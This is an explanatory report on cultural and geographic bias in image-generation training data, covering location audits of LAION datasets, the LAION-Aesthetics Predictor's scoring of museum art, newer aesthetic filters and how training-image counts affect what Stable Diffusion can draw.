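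South America has the smallest share of images, but Africa is more underrepresented relative to its population. Africa has roughly a fifth of the images it would have if shares were proportional to population, and South America, with about 5% of the world's people, has roughly a third. Asia, with 16.7% of the located captions in Re-LAION, is nearly as underrepresented as Africa.

Regional shares vary with the subject of the image. North America supplies 68.8% of the located valleys in Re-LAION but only 22.0% of the located houses, while Europe supplies 60.8% of the houses. Advertising may help explain the difference. The published sample captions include a detached house for sale in Rochester, a flat to rent in Toulouse and a car with driver for hire in Vadodara. Such advertisements nearly always name a town, so the profile partly measures where people advertise property and services online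 in English.

Basu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the number of captions per country and nominal GDP, the total size of a country's economy. They conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but "countries with larger economies" would be more accurate, since the correlation with GDP per person was only 0.22 in Re-LAION. Population (0.26) and the number of internet users (0.34) were also weakly correlated with the number of captions.

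If the researchers correlated raw counts rather than ranks, the 0.82 correlation with GDP may also depend heavily on the United States, which has the largest economy and usually the most captions. The result for houses fits this explanation, since Europe supplies most of them and the correlation falls to 0.28.

### What changes in Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi

Basu and colleagues used the multilingual part of LAION to see how much of the imbalance comes from using English captions. They sampled up to 100,000 captions per thing in four other languages, machine-translated them into English and applied the same method. The table gives the percentage of located captions from each continent.

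| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Captions in each language mostly describe places where people speak it. South America's share is about 16 times as high in Spanish captions as in English ones. Africa's share hardly rises in any of the four languages. French, Arabic or Swahili captions might change that, but the study did not include them.

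The Hindi column covers only five of the 20 things (houses, hotels, bedrooms, apartments and roads) because the researchers dropped anything with fewer than 1,000 captions in a language. Translation errors could also affect all four columns, although they would have to be very common to assign Japan's pictures to another continent.

These results are an argument against leaving the non-English part of LAION-5B out of *MONET*, since translating the captions into English would have kept the pictures. *No Filter* (2024) compared image-recognition models trained only on English image-text pairs with models trained on pairs from the whole web, with the captions translated into English. It tested them on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. The models trained on global data were considerably more accurate for Africa and South America, and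 less accurate for North America and Europe. All the training captions were in English, so the difference came from which image-text pairs the models were trained on. These models recognise pictures and do not generate them, but a generator also depends on having been trained on the relevant images.

### Comparing the pictures with real houses and roads

A low count is not always a sign of neglect. Landlocked countries should have few pictures of beaches. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues therefore found a reference distribution based on real-world statistics and calculated a ratio for each country:

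ratio = country's share of the located images ÷ country's share of the real-world total

They call a country overrepresented if the ratio is at least 1.5 and underrepresented if it is below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Schwöbel and colleagues, whose 2023 study of language models inspired the test, used a threshold of 3 to find extreme cases.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pictures of houses with known locations, and a country has 2% of the world's households. Its proportionate share would be 2,000 pictures. At a threshold of 1.5, the country is overrepresented if it has 3,000 pictures or more and underrepresented if it has fewer than about 1,333. If it has 1,000 pictures, half its proportionate share, its ratio is 0.5, so it is underrepresented at this threshold but not at a threshold of 3, where the limit is about 667.

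The table gives the percentage of countries on either side in Re-LAION.

| Thing | Real-world reference | Underrepresented | Overrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Number of households | 47.5 | 14.5 |
| Car | Motor vehicles per person | 47.1 | 21.1 |
| Hotel | UN tourism statistics | 37.3 | 21.0 |
| Road | Length of the road network | 23.9 | 38.0 |
| Beach | Length of the coastline | 39.1 | 36.9 |
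| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2 | 14.1 |
| Island | Number of islands | 4.9 | 42.9 |
| Jewellery | Value of jewellery exports | 14.1 | 70.8 |

On average, 33.8% of countries are underrepresented and 32.4% are overrepresented. The United States is consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti are often underrepresented.

Some of these reference figures are much better than others. The number of households is a sensible guide to the number of houses, but motor vehicles per person is a poor guide to the number of cars because it ignores the size of the country. By this standard, San Marino should have far more pictures of cars than India. Average elevation has the same fault, since it gives a small highland country such as Lesotho a larger expected share of mountain pictures than Canada. In the island figures, Sweden, Norway and Finland have so many small islands that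 nearly every other country's expected share is tiny, so few countries can fall below it.

Each country also has equal weight in the percentages, so Tuvalu counts as much as India. The result for houses, where nearly half of all countries fall short, is probably the most reliable in the table.

The Re-LAION sample contains 715 pictures of roads in Norway and 274 of roads in Mexico. Mexico's road network is at least four times as long as Norway's, so Norway has more than ten times as many pictures per kilometre of road. At least one of the two countries must therefore fall outside the range that counts as balanced, 0.67 to 1.5, because the top of that range is only 2.25 times the bottom.

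### Why more images need not mean more variety

Norway has more pictures of roads than Mexico, but they are less varied. Basu and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct images. They calculated the CLIP embedding of each of the N images and the similarity between every pair of embeddings. These similarities form a table K with N rows and N columns. The table divided by N has N eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N, which describe how the variation in the set is spread over independent directions. The score is

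Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and replace the group shares in the entropy formula for effective numbers. If all the images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no image resembles any other, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the score is N.

For a set of two images with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. If the similarity is 0.8, these are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4, so the two images count as little more than one. CLIP gives even quite different photographs fairly similar embeddings, which helps explain why hundreds of images can have a score of around ten.

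Norway's 715 road pictures score 8.82 and Mexico's 274 score 13.98. The captions explain much of the difference. The Norwegian ones mostly describe mountains, views and bridges, while the Mexican ones also mention the police, the state and migrants. A higher score is therefore not necessarily better. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate Norwegian roads with scenery and Mexican roads with news events, and it would learn little about ordinary streets in either country.

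Irrelevant images can also raise the score. In the same study's test of Stable Diffusion v1.3 (2022), the kitchen images generated for Morocco scored higher than those for the United States, partly because some of the images for Morocco showed no kitchen.

Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones. The rank correlation between the number of images and their variety, averaged over the 20 things, was 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp. In Re-LAION it ranged from 0.25 for apartments to 0.93 for valleys. But the researchers calculated variety scores only where a country had more than 100 images of a thing. Morocco was just above that threshold for kitchens, with 144 images, while the United States had 30,818. The comparison leaves out the countries with the poorest coverage, so it doesn't show how varied their few images are.

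### The captions that name no place

All of these shares exclude most of the captions, because they name no place that the method can assign to a country. This applies to 55.1% of captions in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp and 58.0% in Conceptual Captions. The proportion varies by subject, and in Re-LAION it is 16.8% for hotels, 83.0% for kitchens and 87.9% for toilets.

The images without a location could greatly change these shares. The United States, Britain and Canada account for 48.0% of the located captions, or about a fifth of all the captions sampled. Their true share could be anywhere from about a fifth, if none of the unlocated images came from these countries, to more than three quarters, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the located captions alone cannot narrow the range.

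People tend to name a place when their readers would not assume it. An American shop that sells kitchens to Americans may have no reason to mention the country, so the images whose captions name no place could be even more American than those whose captions do. They also include stock photographs and drawings that belong to no particular place. Images without a named place may have the most influence on what a generator produces by default, because a prompt such as "a photo of a kitchen" is more like their captions than like captions that give a location.

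The language model was instructed to answer "no" if a caption gives only a continent or a vague region such as the Caribbean, so a caption that reads "village road in Africa" would count as having no location. English captions seem likely to name only the continent more often for Africa than for Europe, and if they do, Africa's 3.8% is somewhat too low.

Estimating locations from the images themselves would not yet solve the problem. Basu and colleagues tested GeoCLIP (2023), a model that estimates where a photograph was taken, on pictures whose captions gave a location. It identified the right country for 55% of the pictures of roads, but only 20% of those of kitchens and 10% of those of jewellery. It did badly on several of the subjects whose captions most often lack a location.

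### From everyday scenes to art

The 20 things are mostly ordinary objects and places, so the study gives only indirect evidence about art. Jewellery and wedding dresses are the closest to cultural artefacts. Among the Re-LAION images whose captions give a location, Asia supplies 39.6% of the jewellery and 30.4% of the wedding dresses, well above its average share of 16.7%. Africa's shares, 5.0% and 4.2%, are only slightly above its average. These figures describe a small part of the images, because more than 85% of the captions for both things have no location. They still suggest that the origins of house and road images are a poor guide to the origins of images of clothing, ornaments or paintings.

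The method would also be difficult to apply to artworks, because a caption can name the place where an object is kept instead of where it was made. Given the invented caption "Benin bronze, British Museum, London", the language model would probably choose the United Kingdom or the modern country of Benin. Both would be wrong, because the object comes from the Kingdom of Benin, in what is now Nigeria. The method already has a similar problem with flags. It counts a sample caption describing a framed American flag under the United States, regardless of where the flag hangs.

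### Who took the pictures

A picture can have the correct country label and still show an outsider's view of that country. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023), which Basu and colleagues cite, found that photographs of African countries on the photo-sharing site Flickr often reflect Western rather than local perspectives. A visitor to Kenya is more likely to photograph a lion than an office, while a resident of Nairobi may do the opposite, but both pictures count equally when images are counted by caption. Africa's 3.8% is therefore the share of located captions that are about Africa, and the share of pictures that Africans took must be smaller.

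Flickr is also a major source for current datasets. *MONET* includes 11.0 million images from YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr uploads, and another 8.0 million from a separate Flickr collection. Researchers can link a Flickr photograph to an account and try to work out where the account's owner lives, whereas the alt-text on a web page rarely gives any clue about the photographer.

A dataset made up largely of flattering pictures would leave out much of what a country's residents see every day. Outsiders' pictures are not necessarily worse in this respect, since local businesses also publish flattering ones. Pictures of Norway's scenic roads, for example, could come from foreign tourists or from the Norwegian tourist industry.

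People's appearance is an equally unreliable guide to where a picture was taken. *REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for finding bias in image datasets, examined COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. Of COCO's images of people with darker skin, 58.2% came from North America and Europe. A model trained on them would learn about darker-skinned people mainly from pictures taken on two continents where a small minority of them live. Counting skin tones alone could make a dataset seem quite diverse even if it had hardly any pictures from Africa or South Asia.

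### Searching the captions for country names

A simpler way to locate images is to search their captions for country names. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using an earlier, smaller LAION dataset, of which they could still download about 376 million images. To study the people in the images, they listed countries and related terms for each of seven racial or ethnic categories, such as East Asian or Middle Eastern, and retrieved the images whose captions contained one of the terms.

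In addition to the captions, the researchers used three vision-language models to label a sample of a million images per category, and kept only the images for which all three labels matched the search term. They then trained a classifier on 25,000 images per category and applied it to nearly 200 million detected people. Its agreement with human labellers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa between two human labellers was only slightly higher, at 0.654, which means that much of the classifier's error comes from ambiguity in the categories.

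Searching captions for country names works well enough for collecting examples, which doesn't require finding most of the relevant images, but it would be a poor way to measure how often each country appears. None of the ten sample captions with a location that Basu and colleagues published contains the name of a country. They name places such as Calgary, Sochi, Hokitika and Copacabana Beach, or use an adjective, as in "American flag". A search for "New Zealand" would miss the caption about a hotel in Hokitika. Searches for country names could also return false matches, because Turkey, Jordan and Chad are also ordinary English words or personal names.

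The racial categories do not show which country an image comes from either. A person the classifier labels Black may live in Lagos, London or Atlanta, and someone labelled White may be Argentine or Polish. The annotations are useful for studying how captions describe different groups of people, but they contain little information about the culture an image shows.

### Looking for visible signs of culture

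Aubin and colleagues audited *MONET* in May 2026 without using the captions. They used Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), a vision-language model, to label each image in a sample by region and cultural origin, among other things. They instructed the model to look for specific evidence, such as local dress, traditional architecture or signs, before choosing a label. They also instructed it not to infer a culture from a picture's colours, and to answer "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient.

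Europe and North America dominated the region labels, as they did the cultural labels. Skin tones clustered in the middle of a six-point scale, with fewer people at either end. Most of the images contained no people, so an audit based on faces would have covered only a minority of the dataset.

This approach can use images whose captions name no place, and its labels reflect culture more closely than country labels do. A photograph of a Korean wedding in Los Angeles could be labeled "Asian" or "Asian American", whereas a caption would place it in the United States. But many pictures contain no visible sign of a culture. A modern kitchen in Lagos may look much like one in Lisbon, and the model should label both "unknown".

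The categories are also uneven in scope. The model answered in its own words and the researchers sorted the answers afterwards, which may be why "Italian" and "southwestern American" appear alongside "European" and "North American". "Asian" covers everything from Tamil temples to Japanese gardens, and all of Africa has a single label.

The labelling model may add its own bias, because vision-language models tend to recognise Western scenes better than African or Asian ones. If Qwen3-VL recognises a Bavarian farmhouse but not a Hausa one, it will label the first "European" and the second "unknown", and the dataset will look more Western than it is. Aubin and colleagues used only this model, and suggest checking its labels against other models or human reviewers. Until someone does, the size of the Western majority is uncertain. However, Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different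 method, in datasets that supplied about half of *MONET*'s images.

The audit includes AI-generated images. About 13% of *MONET* consists of images that the researchers generated with FLUX.1 schnell (2024), Z-Image (2025) and FLUX.2 klein (2026), so a random sample of 5 million would include about 660,000 of them. Their cultural make-up reflects the prompts and the tendencies of those models, so the audit partly measures the output of earlier generators, which new models are then trained on.

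The audit also used a model to classify each image as a stereotype or not, and the model rarely flagged one. But judging images separately can miss stereotypes, which often lie in the collection rather than in any one picture. A photograph of elephants in Kenya is accurate, so the model would have no reason to flag it, even if nine in ten pictures of Kenya showed wildlife.

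## How the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor filters art by taste

Many developers apply aesthetic filters to web images, and these filters can remove pictures from a culture that already has few. The best-studied filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built it in 2022 to pick attractive images out of LAION-5B.

### How the predictor scores an image

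As Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains, the model predicts what people would answer if someone asked how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10. CLIP first converts the image into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the predictor turns these into a score. The copy of the code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers. Neural networks normally apply a non-linear function between layers, but this code leaves those functions out. Without them, the five layers are equivalent to a single weighted sum:

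score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₇₆₈u₇₆₈ + b

Here u₁ to u₇₆₈ are the numbers in the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights are the same for every image, so the predictor cannot apply one standard to bowls and another to landscapes. If the numbers that CLIP produces for a plain grey background lower the score of a dull product photo, they also lower the score of a museum's photo of a bowl with the same background.

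Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images that had English captions and published several overlapping subsets.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The developers of Stable Diffusion v1 (2022) trained it on the images that scored 5 or higher. The smallest subset became popular with researchers. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, an audit of the predictor by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, lists papers that used this subset to fine-tune generators, test new training methods and build further datasets. Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated images. Ding and colleagues (2024), for example, measured the damage from attacks on training data by the share of a model's images that still scored above 6.5.

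### What the predictor makes of a museum

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 3,284, or 1.3%, scored 6 or higher. That is a higher rate than for the web images in LAION-5B, but it varies greatly among the museum's 19 departments, ten of which are listed in the table.

| Department | Images | Scored 6 or higher | Pass rate | Median score |
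|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 21% | 5.73 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 548 | 8% | 5.40 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 4% | 4.93 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 474 | 4% | 4.86 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 435 | 0.7% | 5.06 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 | 0.1% | 4.56 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 | 0.03% | 4.72 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 3 | 0.02% | 4.65 |
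| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 | 0.02% | 4.29 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0% | 4.71 |

An image from European Paintings is about 180 times as likely to pass the filter as one from Islamic Art. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western art and some Japanese art. They call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor scores all art by white Western taste.

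The lower half of the table fits that conclusion less well. European sculpture and decorative arts pass less often than Islamic art, and so does Greek and Roman art, which has the lowest median score of any department. If the predictor simply favoured the Western canon, marble statues and Greek vases should do well. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern. How museums photograph their holdings may matter too, since a photo of a painting usually contains only the painting, while a photo of a vase shows an object against an empty backdrop.

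Chance could also explain why none of the 6,191 images from the department of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or higher. If they passed at the same rate as images of European sculpture and decorative arts, about two would be expected to pass, and a zero would occur by chance about one time in seven. The two departments' median scores are also practically identical, so the museum scores give little reason to think that the predictor scores African carvings lower than European ones. It gives low scores to nearly all carvings, but this still affects traditions unequally, because European art also has thousands of paintings that pass.

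But flatness cannot explain everything. The Islamic department also owns flat pictures, including pages from Persian and Indian manuscripts. Even if all 15 of its passing images were such paintings, they would pass as often as European paintings only if the department had just 71 of them among its 13,054 images. It surely has many more, so something other than flatness must be lowering their scores.

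Realism is a likely candidate for the quality the predictor rewards. Persian miniaturists generally did not use cast shadows or a single vanishing point, which are among the features that make a European landscape resemble a photograph. Taylor and colleagues point out that Western critics judged pictures for centuries by how well they imitated reality. A filter that rewards realism will therefore favour Western art and other traditions that pursued it, even if the filter contains no information about where a picture comes from.

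These cut-offs are all stricter than the 5 that the developers of Stable Diffusion v1 used. Taylor and colleagues do not give pass rates at 5, but four departments have medians above it and would therefore keep more than half of their images: European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and the Robert Lehman Collection, which is largely European. Asian Art's median is just below 5, so nearly half of its images would pass, compared with 4% at a cut-off of 6. The differences between departments must therefore be much smaller at 5 than at 6.

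### Why Hokusai and Hiroshige score so well

At a cut-off of 6.5, only 177 of the museum's images remain. The Japanese artists Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige have the most, with 32 and 23, followed by the American landscape painter William Trost Richards with six.

These scores are weak evidence about Asian art in general. The 177 images that scored 6.5 or higher include 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and the Asian Art department has exactly 60 images in that range, so they are probably the same ones. If so, no Chinese, Korean or Indian work in the department scored that high.

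Taylor and colleagues connect the high scores to the West's long fascination with Japanese art, which is plausible because European painters such as Monet and Van Gogh collected these prints. But Hokusai and Hiroshige account for 55 of the 60, and all other Japanese printmakers together account for only five. Western collectors also prized Kitagawa Utamaro's portraits of women and Tōshūsai Sharaku's portraits of actors, so if the fascination with Japan were the main cause, more of these would probably be among the 60.

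Subject matter fits the numbers better. Hokusai and Hiroshige are famous for landscapes, and both borrowed from European perspective, which gives many of their scenes visible depth. Fame could also contribute. The web is full of copies of Hokusai's Great Wave, so CLIP will have learned to represent it in detail. The audit cannot separate these causes. Comparing the two artists' landscapes with their pictures of people would help, because the country, period and technique would stay the same.

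### Which Western paintings fail

The predictor also removes much of the Western canon. Taylor and colleagues scored the 81,444 works in WikiArt, which are mostly Western. Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

The highest scores went to two painters of Paris street scenes, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Of Cortès's 214 works, 208 scored 6.5 or higher, as did 168 of Blanchard's 170. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works reached that score, and none of Andy Warhol's 107 or Salvador Dalí's 479. Cortès and Blanchard also distort the results for cityscapes. If all of their high-scoring works are cityscapes, they make up about 70% of the cityscapes that scored 6.5 or higher.

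Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. This fits the low scores of abstract art, but not those of Impressionist paintings, which reached 6 almost as often (38%) as works in the Realism category (39%) despite their loose brushwork. Dalí's work may be another exception, since his best-known paintings are meticulously realistic, although WikiArt also has many of his drawings and illustrations. The predictor seems to give higher scores to pleasant, recognisable scenes, whether or not they look like photographs.

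Two other tests give conflicting evidence on whether the predictor favors photorealism. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in photographs of 210 real people. The unaltered photographs tended to score highest, and changing the rest of the picture lowered scores about as much as changing the skin. Xu takes this as support for a preference for photorealism but notes that it has no bearing on how the predictor ranks art. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on Baidu's image model, found that the predictor overrates AI-generated pictures, casual snapshots and anime, which is far from photorealistic.

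### What the captions show

Taylor and colleagues also compared the captions of LAION images above and below 6.5, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures whether two things occur together more often than they would by chance. For a word in a caption and a high score, it is

PMI = log [ P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score)) ]

The fraction is the chance that an image with the word in its caption scores highly, divided by the chance that any image does. About one in 1,920 images in the 1.2-billion-image set scored 6.5 or higher. Suppose a word appears in 19,200 captions. If ten of those images score that high, the word makes no difference and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if 20 do, because the fraction is then 2, and negative if only five do.

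Among the words for groups of people that Taylor and colleagues searched for, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Fewer high-scoring images than expected had captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to score high than those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims.

The results for regions seem to contradict the museum scores, because images whose captions mention Asian or African people did better than those that mention Europeans or Caucasians. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this is because captions seldom say that someone is white. A high-scoring European portrait would then not count as European. The search terms may also match captions that have nothing to do with people. "African" appears in captions about elephants and sunsets, and "white" usually describes a colour. Such matches could explain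 why "white" appears in 9,617 high-scoring captions while "Latino" and its variants appear in 26, even though both have a PMI of −0.95.

A PMI of −0.95 means that such images score highly about 0.4 times as often as average if the logarithm is natural, or about half as often if it is base 2. The figure for "Latino" is also imprecise because it is based on only 26 images. The caption results are therefore poor evidence about culture, while the museum records at least identify each object and where it comes from.

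### Whose ratings trained the predictor

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's origins using code, blog posts and an unlisted YouTube video that they found through an old message in LAION's chat server. Schuhmann trained the predictor on three sets of rated images.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
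| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Type of image | Contest photographs | AI-generated pictures | Web images |
| Raters | Users of a photography site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) contains photographs and votes from 2002 to 2012 on dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site. Less than a third of the world's population was online in those years, and Taylor and colleagues infer that most of the voters were Western photographers. For Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, volunteers generated pictures with early models and rated them. Biderman reports more than 176,000 ratings in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*. According to the dataset's documentation, most participants probably lived in the United States or Europe, and their taste leans towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. LAION-Logos was meant to teach the predictor about images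 that contain text. In his announcement, Schuhmann gives its size as 15,000 images, well below Taylor and colleagues' count.

Schuhmann included each dataset once, without weighting it by its number of ratings. An AVA photograph's target score averages ratings from about 210 people, while a Simulacra image's score usually comes from one person. Since each image counts equally in training, one Simulacra rating has about 175 times the influence of one AVA rating. Simulacra's 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of its ratings, so they probably determined the scores of about 30% of all the training images.

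The three datasets also measure different things. Simulacra and LAION-Logos volunteers rated each image on its own, while AVA voters judged how well a photograph fit a contest theme, such as skyscapes. A 6 in one AVA contest is therefore not comparable to a 6 in another. The computer scientists who compiled AVA found that contests about unpleasant emotions, such as fear, tended to have lower scores. A model trained on these scores could learn to rate frightening images lower in general, which might include images of a guardian demon or a mask designed to inspire terror.

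The predictor learned only from average votes, and averaging also discards disagreement. A picture that ten people rate 5 has the same average as one that five people rate 1 and five rate 9. The AVA dataset includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and voters disagreed most about unconventional ones.

Schuhmann made several of the remaining choices by eye. He tried networks that predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but preferred the linear version because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best to him. In the video, he says he weighted the datasets equally because of his own "subjective taste". For an earlier version of the predictor, LAION had judged from samples that all images scoring above 5 were good enough for training image generators. Schuhmann was open about these limits and invited others to experiment with larger sets of ratings and other designs. Taylor and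 colleagues found that LAION had not released a replacement by January 2026.

These origins make a Western bias likely, but they do not prove that the raters caused the museum scores. CLIP could also be a cause, because the predictor can only use what CLIP's embeddings capture. Separating the two effects would require training the same predictor on ratings from other people, such as potters and calligraphers in Iran, and scoring the museum again.

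*Representing Beauty* (2025) argues that cultural familiarity is unlikely to explain the similarities in how vision models represent beautiful images. It found that different models' embeddings agree more closely on aesthetic images than on unaesthetic ones, even when one model is ChineseCLIP, which was trained almost entirely on Chinese data. But the images came from AVA, so the "aesthetic" ones were those that the contest voters liked. The finding may show that such photographs share visual properties that any model can detect, but it does not show that Chinese viewers would rank them as the voters did, or that the ranking would work for ceramics.

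### Whether current models use similar filters

Nobody outside the companies knows whether most leading commercial models depend on this predictor. Stability AI said it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) it mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data.

Developers of open models disclose more, and aesthetic filtering is still common among them. *BlendFusion* (2026), a method for making synthetic training images, includes LAION's predictor as an optional step. Others use newer scorers. *Fine-T2I* (2026) uses Aesthetic Predictor V2.5 to select generated images for fine-tuning. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) removes images that score below 60 on ArtiMuse, a vision-language model that judges aesthetics, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises its ArtiMuse cut-off from 60 to 65 late in training. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses its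 own scorer, built from judgments about which of two images is better.

The museum scores do not apply to these newer filters, which may rate art quite differently. Baidu's team asked people with training in art, design or photography, many of them from Chinese institutions such as the Central Academy of Fine Arts, to rank 1,000 images. Their rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the LAION predictor's scores, where 1 would mean the same order. ArtiMuse reached 0.43, and Baidu's own scorer, trained on similar rankings, reached 0.74.

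*ERNIE-Image* presents this as evidence that its scorer is more accurate, but that accuracy is measured against the taste of those raters, who are only one group. The paper faults ArtiMuse for giving high scores to amateur photographs of people dancing together in parks, on the grounds that most viewers would not find them beautiful. Group dancing in parks is a common part of daily life in Chinese cities. A filter that marks such photographs down will make this part of Chinese culture rarer in the training data, even if the scorer was built in China.

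### How much a filter changes the finished model

Even when developers disclose a filter, its effect on the generated pictures is uncertain. A low score removes an image from one stage of training, but other sources or later stages may contain similar images. For example, if a web filter removes pictures of bowls, an unfiltered museum collection could supply thousands of similar ones.

The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest available experiment. Two copies of a small early model were trained, one on about 1.18 billion images from Re-LAION and the other on the 43% that passed an additional filter. The filter removed, among other things, images with extreme brightness, strong colours, unusual proportions or watermarks. The copy trained on the filtered images was no better on any of the four tests and clearly worse on two. It scored 0.12 for writing legible text inside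 pictures, while the other copy scored 0.52.

None of the filter's rules targeted text, so a general quality filter can apparently destroy an ability its designers did not mean to affect. It could damage cultural knowledge in the same way. But the filter did not include an aesthetic score, and the developers did not test cultural knowledge and trained each copy only once. To measure the effect of filtering by taste, someone would have to repeat the experiment with an aesthetic filter and prompt both copies for images of subjects such as Iznik tiles and Yoruba carvings.

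### Replacing a single score

Taylor and colleagues propose descriptive measures rather than a better universal score, because they doubt that one number can represent beauty. They also do not think that including more non-Western art is always beneficial. Their measures would describe qualities such as how photorealistic an image is or which visual culture it belongs to. Developers would then have to state which qualities they selected for, and artists could choose a model that suited their work. The AVA dataset included similar labels in 2012 for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Companies may have little reason to adopt the idea, since a model that is best for one kind of picture is harder to advertise than one that is best overall.

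After their filtering experiment, the MOSS-Image developers decided to keep flawed images and mention the flaws in the captions. The model can then learn what a watermark or a blurred face looks like without treating it as normal. The same approach would work for style. A picture could stay in the dataset with a caption that describes it as flat and without shadows.

Other researchers are trying to predict the taste of individuals. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collected 70,000 ratings of 5,000 images generated by FLUX.2 (2025) and Nano Banana (2025), with about 15 people rating each image. Its model uses 5 to 15 of a new person's ratings to predict what else they will like. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) tests such predictions on LAPIS, a dataset of 11,723 artworks, each rated by about 24 people, which also records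 the raters' age, education and knowledge of art. These datasets preserve the disagreements that an average hides. But they can represent a culture's taste only if enough people from that culture take part, and they are far smaller than the collections that developers need to filter.

A developer could also keep the existing scorer but compare each image only with others of its kind. *ERNIE-Image* sorts its images into 10,000 visual categories and samples the higher-scoring images within each category more often. It also gives more weight to categories with higher scores overall, which brings back some of the original bias. With the museum's images, keeping the top 1.3% of each department would yield about 172 Islamic works instead of 15, and 82 from Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania instead of none. The predictor's scores would still determine which 82 were kept, probably favoring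 objects whose photographs most resemble the images that contest voters and AI enthusiasts liked.

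## How the number of training images affects what Stable Diffusion can draw

How much harm a filter does to a tradition depends partly on how many images a model needs to learn it. Researchers can study this with the early versions of Stable Diffusion because the models and the LAION datasets behind them are public. They count the training images that show a given thing (its concept frequency) and compare that count with what the model draws. Most of this work uses versions from 2022. Later models have different text encoders and often undisclosed training data, so the exact numbers below probably don't apply to them.

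### Counting an artist's images

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, tried to find the imitation threshold, the number of training images above which a model can recognisably reproduce a style or a face. They treated each artist as having one style and took two sets of 400 artists from WikiArt. The "classical" set came from movements such as Baroque and Impressionism, and the "modern" set from movements such as Expressionism and Pop Art. Two further sets contained 400 politicians and 400 celebrities. For each artist, the method has four steps:

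1. Software finds all the LAION captions that contain the artist's name and downloads up to 100,000 of the images.
2. CLIP discards the images that are not artworks. A second model, which produces embeddings of artistic style, discards those that do not resemble the artist's works on WikiArt.
3. Stable Diffusion generates 1,000 images, 200 for each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X".
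4. The style model compares the generated images with the ten training images that are most similar to them. The average cosine similarity is the artist's imitation score.

The images have to be checked because a caption can name a painter whose work isn't in the image. On average, only about 60% of the images whose captions named a person or an artist showed that person or the artist's style.

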